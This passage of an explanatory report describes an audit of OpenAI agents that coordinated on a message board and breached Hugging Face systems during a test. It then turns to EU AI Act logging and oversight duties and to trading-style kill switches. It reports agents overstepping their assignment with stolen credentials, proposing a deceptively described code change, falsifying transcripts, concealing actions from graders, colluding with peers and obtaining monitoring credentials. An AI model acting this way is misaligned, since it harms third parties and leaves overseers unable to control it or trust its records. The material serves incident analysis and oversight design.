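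Other records partly confirm Hugging Face's account of the main events. OpenAI also dates the break-in to 11 July, and the agents' transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut them off on 13 July. Some details are harder to match. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face puts the first command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed case of full control in a sandbox rented by another company's customer is at 11:34 that day. The two companies may mean different machines, or OpenAI may have required stronger proof.

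### Three investigators and six days

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for two days at the end of July and returned twice in August, for two days each time. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files that they could identify, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Reading the messages alone would take one person 525 hours at 30 seconds each. A single transcript often ran to many millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million, reading them all at normal speed would take one person about 34 years of full-time work.

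The investigators therefore had to search and sample. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way can show how agents carried out the attack, but it does not reliably show how many saw the message board and stayed out. After the investigators raised gaps in their data, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main board's location. This search found 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set.

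To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had posted each one. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had small pieces missing, they estimated that they could see a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

This check was sensible, but it could not reveal activity missing from both the messages and the transcripts, because OpenAI had supplied both. The investigators also found agents sharing files outside Artifactory, but think this was a small part of the total.

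The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct all the timestamps in the time available. It retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which the investigators used to test a method of estimating the rest. If OpenAI had stored a timestamp with every action, the investigators could have spent the hours they used for this on examining the agents' conduct.

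### What the reasoning added

Hugging Face could only infer the agents' motive from their actions. In the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company says it believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to steal them.

Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the software would also check how they had got it. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test.

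The investigators' explanation seems more likely, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. The motive also matters for prevention, because a company that thinks its agents wanted the answers might hide the answers better, which would not have removed the motive the investigators describe.

The reasoning also showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their assignment. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it. They often reasoned that they were helping their "peers". When agents discussed concealing what they had done, they usually aimed to fool the scoring software rather than people.

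### AI analysts with poor judgement

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did most of the searching and sorting. Its agents classified messages, looked for patterns and selected passages for the investigators to read. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings.

Wijk and colleagues spot-checked this work and found serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

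Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as something harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

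The investigators saw no clear case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out. A second reviewer built on the same model may miss the same problems as the first, so agreement between the two is weak evidence. A different model could have been a more independent check, although it would have had its own weaknesses.

People also struggled to interpret the messages. "PHASEONE" was part of the name of an agent that was organising much of the work, but until their third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought it referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects.

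Hugging Face used AI both to detect the attack and to reconstruct it, and Wijk and colleagues say their investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, is therefore too sweeping in arguing that the idea of countering rogue AI with more AI was tested in this incident and "came up short". The errors are still a good reason to trust an AI-generated summary less than the records behind it, and to have people read the passages on which an important conclusion depends.

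### Records that agents could reach

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small tests. They found no large-scale falsification, but acknowledge that they could have missed a more skilful attempt. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its monitors and graders. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

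An investigator therefore needs at least one record from a source the agent cannot alter, such as a separate system's log of the commands that actually ran. Making the transcripts tamper-evident would only have preserved the false entries.

The message board had a similar weakness. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained enough control that they could have changed or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered it significantly, but could not be certain. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used these to interfere with the tool, but a monitoring tool is also safer if the agents it monitors cannot obtain its credentials.

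### The argument over access

Before the audit, METR described what a thorough investigation of an AI agent's misconduct would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal, and the table compares it with the access that Wijk and colleagues had.

| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
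| See complete transcripts | They saw about 1,300, many with small gaps |
| Interview staff | They spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |
| Allow weeks or months for a full investigation | They had six days on site |

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigation did not cover whether similar incidents had happened before, whether the agents would have done something worse or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later.

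The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation process. Public knowledge of the decisions of 27 June and early July therefore depends largely on OpenAI's report, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before publication and did not try to verify. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but it does not say whether they examined those decisions.

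OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the research model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

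Critics of these terms argue that an investigation is not independent if the company involved chooses the questions, supplies the evidence and can redact the findings. Investigators who hope to be invited again also have a reason to keep the company happy. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say they were aware that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

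They also defend OpenAI's cooperation. The company invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data, gave them unredacted transcripts and let them question staff during a busy period. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI's technical report describes the review as independent but does not address criticism of the review's terms.

The criticism is strongest on the questions that the agreement excluded. The audit cannot establish why the model learned to behave this way or whether OpenAI's managers responded properly. The restrictions matter less for the findings about how agents worked together, because the investigators could compare the agents' messages with their reasoning and found much that embarrassed the company. Readers cannot examine the transcripts, so they still have to trust the investigators' account of the evidence.

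### What OpenAI changed

The one-hour limit for alerts and pauses and the wider use of reasoning monitors, both described earlier, were among OpenAI's responses to the intrusion. When the company published its report on 26 August, it was working on further changes:

- It would define warning signs that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
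- It would specify which teams must take part in a response and who can decide to pause work or isolate a system.
- It was building software to find and stop tests across the whole company by model, agent or task.
- It was working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop the tests. But the company made this estimate after learning how the attack had unfolded, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar attack.

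An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI had two weeks to act and did not stop the tests. The rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can establish that an alert is false could matter more than the extra monitoring. It would have required the June responders to pause the run, because they had found real misconduct. However, OpenAI announced the rule for its reasoning monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. OpenAI says the new escalation system will also cover security alerts, but does not say whether they will carry the same deadline.

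Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. The Next Web describes a later case in which agents shared ways around a website's restrictions and set up backup pages when moderators removed their work. OpenAI's monitoring did not uncover this activity. Some account names and internet traffic suggested a connection with OpenAI, but The Next Web cautions that neither proves the agents belonged to the company.

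## Rules on logs, oversight and reaction time

OpenAI chose its own limit of about an hour for pausing a run after a warning. The EU's AI Act will require logs and human oversight for some agents, but it doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to step in. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, where software has long acted faster than people, require alerts to appear within five seconds.

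### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act's duties on logging and oversight apply only to *high-risk* systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. Stand-alone systems are high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, this covers AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other high-risk group is AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

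A coding agent such as Claude Code would normally fall outside these groups, as would the agent that tidied the office manager's database. An agent that screens job applicants is included because Annex III lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

The duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (text on EUR-Lex) moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They did not change the wording of the four articles discussed here. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national preparations, which had made compliance harder than expected. One of the unfinished standards covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

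Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to agents already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Vendors often replace the language model inside an agent, and Article 111 gives no test for whether a new model is a significant change.

### What the log must allow

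Suppose a retailer buys an agent to screen 1,000 applicants for store manager jobs. The agent reads each CV, extracts the years of experience, calculates a score and emails a rejection to anyone below a threshold. On the morning after the deadline, it rejects 600 people in four minutes. But it can't read employment dates in two-column CVs, so it has recorded those applicants as having no experience.

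The AI Act calls the vendor the *provider* and the retailer the *deployer*, and divides the work between them:

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
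| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint capable overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes that logs must serve. Logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the vendor monitor the system after selling it, and let the retailer monitor it in use.

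A useful log for the two-column fault would record the file the agent read, the experience it extracted, the criteria it applied, the score and the time of the email. Someone could then list every applicant recorded as having zero years of experience and open a few of their CVs. With a log of only scores and emails, they would see 600 rejections but not that the agent had misread anything.

Article 12 does not say which of these fields the log needs, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* confirms that the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record. The only exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for which the log must also identify the people who verified the result. A hiring log could therefore leave out the recruiter's name. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats six fields as mandatory, including the time,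 the input and the operator's identity. The list is sensible, but it goes beyond what Article 12 spells out for a hiring agent.

A company must keep its logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the retailer may control none of the logs, so it should secure access in its contract. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover the AI system in question or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

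Six months is also short compared with the time available for enforcement. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, act against the operators it supervises for up to five years after an infringement. It can order them to retain data, but they may have lawfully deleted the logs it needs before it issues the order.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the retailer's recruiter, this would mean being able to:

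- know that the agent struggles with unusual layouts, and notice when a surprising number of people score zero;
- remain aware of automation bias when reading the agent's scores;
- interpret a score correctly, for instance by opening the CV beside it;
- ignore, override or reverse a rejection;
- stop the agent with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The Act does not define a safe state for hiring. If the recruiter stops the agent after 300 emails, a reasonable interpretation is that the agent sends no more emails and the remaining applications stay undecided. A system that stopped sending but left all 600 people marked as rejected would not be in a safe state, because someone might later act on those marks.

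Article 26 requires the retailer to assign oversight to someone with enough training, authority and support, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. The retailer must also tell applicants that an AI system is involved in decisions about them. An organisation chart naming the recruiter would be weak evidence of oversight. IAPP's account of evidence gaps recommends recording who reviews, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention and where they escalate problems.

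Guda and colleagues interpret Article 14 as requiring that overseers have actual authority to halt the system. They are right that overseers must have this authority, but the duty to give it to them comes from Article 26. The distinction matters because a vendor can supply a good stop button and a retailer can still forbid its recruiter to press it without a director's consent.

The duty on automation bias is weak because the system must only enable the recruiter to remain aware of the bias, and none of the four articles sets a minimum share of errors the recruiter must catch. Awareness is a poor substitute for a test. Among the developers described earlier, those who knew of problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The retailer could test the recruiter by adding 20 applications with known errors to the queue and counting how many the recruiter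 finds.

### No deadline for the person

None of the four articles sets a reaction time. Oversight must be effective while the system is in use, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A lawyer could argue that this already implies a time limit, because oversight is not effective if the harm is complete before anyone can respond. The vendor would then have to work out the deadline itself, and an authority might disagree with it years later.

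The retailer's case has at least two possible deadlines. The recruiter has four minutes to stop the last rejection email, but perhaps three weeks to reconsider the rejected applicants before someone else gets the job. A vendor would prefer the second deadline and has a fair argument for it, because the recruiter can write to the applicants again. But some of them may have accepted other jobs by then.

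Driouich and colleagues add the missing condition about time, counting it as a compliance gap if an overseer cannot disregard, override and reverse an output within an "operational response time". They don't give a figure either, though their results suggest why one would help. Their software looks for gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires, and it made no mistakes on log retention because it only had to compare the stated period with six months. The test was small, with 41 questionnaire items from nine systems. But a human inspector would also find it easier to check a six-month period than to apply a word like "effective", whose meaning might be disputed at length.

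The amendments also provide for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 12, 14 and 26. These could require vendors to state how quickly an overseer must respond to each serious kind of harm, and to show that an overseer can respond in that time. This would be more useful than a single deadline for every system, because a hiring agent and an insulin pump need different deadlines.

### Checking every action or checking the result

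Some people who work on compliance think the Act already requires more than this for agents. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the Commission's discussion forum that does not represent the Commission's view, argues that a company must be able to show oversight of each action. An agent may have permission to read, export and delete data, and each call can look harmless by itself, but together the calls can amount to theft. Testing the model beforehand won't reveal which sequence of calls it will make later.

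The post therefore recommends recording whether each consequential action was allowed, refused or referred, and why. It also recommends including uncertainty in risk scores. An action with a risk score of 0.4 deserves more caution if the risk could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if the range is 0.35 to 0.45, and the wider range might be a reason to refer it to a person. The post points readers to Vaara, an open-source tool that keeps this kind of evidence.

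This is a good argument for logging every action, because the retailer can't find the misread CVs without a record of each one. But it overstates what the law requires, since Article 14 calls for measures in proportion to the risk and doesn't mention individual actions.

Human review of every action would also be slow. If the hiring agent takes 12 actions per applicant, the recruiter would get 12,000 approval requests. Reviewing them at 10 seconds each would take 33 hours, and the recruiter would probably start approving them out of habit, as people do with permission prompts. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervision agency, says that human intervention in every decision cycle "in many cases is not possible or desirable". It adds that the less a person can oversee, the more checking and governance the system needs.

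Remy Wehrung replied to the post that banks do not review every keystroke of every employee. He thought the more basic question was why anyone had given the agent permission to read, export and delete in the first place. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and send a small fraction to people. If software referred 2 per cent of the hiring agent's actions to the recruiter, there would be 240 to examine. The recruiter could spend two minutes on each, twelve times as long as before, and finish in eight hours instead of 33. Wehrung and Sirkkavaara eventually agreed that companies need both limits set in advance and evidence from the run.

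The release gate that Kainan and Hershman propose would need less human review, because it involves a person only if the record is missing or a rule requires one. At the retailer, all 600 rejections would wait at the gate before any email went out. Ordinary software could check that every rejection had a score and a criterion behind it, but not whether the score was fair.

A review of single actions could miss the unfairness too, because one applicant with zero years of experience looks like a beginner. In this case a simple count would probably expose the problem sooner, since 140 such applicants, all with two-column CVs, look like a software fault. The forum post, however, dismisses aggregates as insufficient for Article 14.

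### Five-second alerts in trading

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Under Article 16, a firm must monitor this trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not answer to that trader must do this monitoring. Their monitoring systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

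The five-second limit applies only to the software. The regulation requires people to respond in a timely way, and it requires a process for remedial action as soon as possible after an alert, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary. So even the trading rules do not specify how many seconds a person may take. But a firm can no longer blame a slow response on delays in its own reporting.

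Article 12 of the regulation requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. The function does not reverse completed trades. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.

Article 15 requires limits that take effect without human action. Software must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before it is sent, and must limit the number of messages the firm sends. Firms must also use a *throttle*, which counts how many times an algorithm has repeated a strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the trading system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

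### Knight Capital's 97 emails

The failure of Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, shows how little a warning can achieve. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a Knight technician failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August 2012, new orders activated this function, which kept sending orders without recording that the customers already had their shares.

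From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent emails to a group of staff that named the order system and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. Knight had about 89 minutes to fix the fault before it could do any harm, far more time than most overseers in this report had.

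After the market opened, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million. That averages nearly 1,500 trades and about $170,000 in losses a second, although Knight took part of the loss later, when it got rid of the shares.

Staff realised after the market opened that something was wrong, but Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident. Its technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. They would have done better to disconnect the system first and look for the cause afterwards, which is also the sensible order after an agent deletes a database.

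Knight's $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades might have helped, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. The SEC found that Knight's controls broke the agency's market access rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

With a European-style five-second alert, Knight's staff would have learned sooner that trading had gone wrong, but they would still have had no procedure to follow. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have undone the completed trades or stopped the servers from sending new orders. An automatic throttle would have suited this fault better, because Power Peg kept repeating itself and a throttle counts repetitions. It would have worked only if it counted independently of the faulty code.

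### How far trading resembles other agent work

Financial supervisors have themselves been reluctant to stretch existing rules to agents. Guda and colleagues report that US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI from it as "novel and rapidly evolving". The European trading rules rely on features of the market that many agents' tasks lack:

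| | Trading algorithm | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to limit | Price, value and volume of each order | Rejections an hour or the share of applicants scoring zero, neither of which shows whether a rejection was fair |
| Cancelling | Trading venues have a standard way to withdraw an unexecuted order | The agent's tools may have no cancel function, and nobody can recall a sent email |
| Who bears the loss | Often the firm, which sees it within minutes | The applicant, who may never learn that the agent misread a CV |

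The last difference weakens the incentive to monitor, because an employer that turns away good applicants may never find out, whereas Knight could not have overlooked its losses for long.

Designers can create some of the missing features. The agent could hold its rejections in a queue for 24 hours, which would make each one similar to an unexecuted order. Without the queue, it sends two and a half emails a second. If an alert came after five seconds and the recruiter took another 33 seconds to respond, as the office manager did, about 95 rejections would already have gone out. With the queue, the recruiter could cancel all of them, but applicants would wait one more day for an answer. A company can't delay the agent's replies when a customer needs help at once, so in those cases it has to rely more on limiting what the agent may do.

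Throttles would also carry over to many agents, because counting actions doesn't require understanding the task. The office manager's agent could have a cap of 100 deletions, after which it must stop and ask. If the manager did want 3,000 accounts deleted, the cap would interrupt the work once. If the deletion was a mistake, the agent would stop with 2,900 accounts still in the database. But a cap of 100 would not have saved the forty accounts that failed the import check, and at PocketOS a single request deleted everything.
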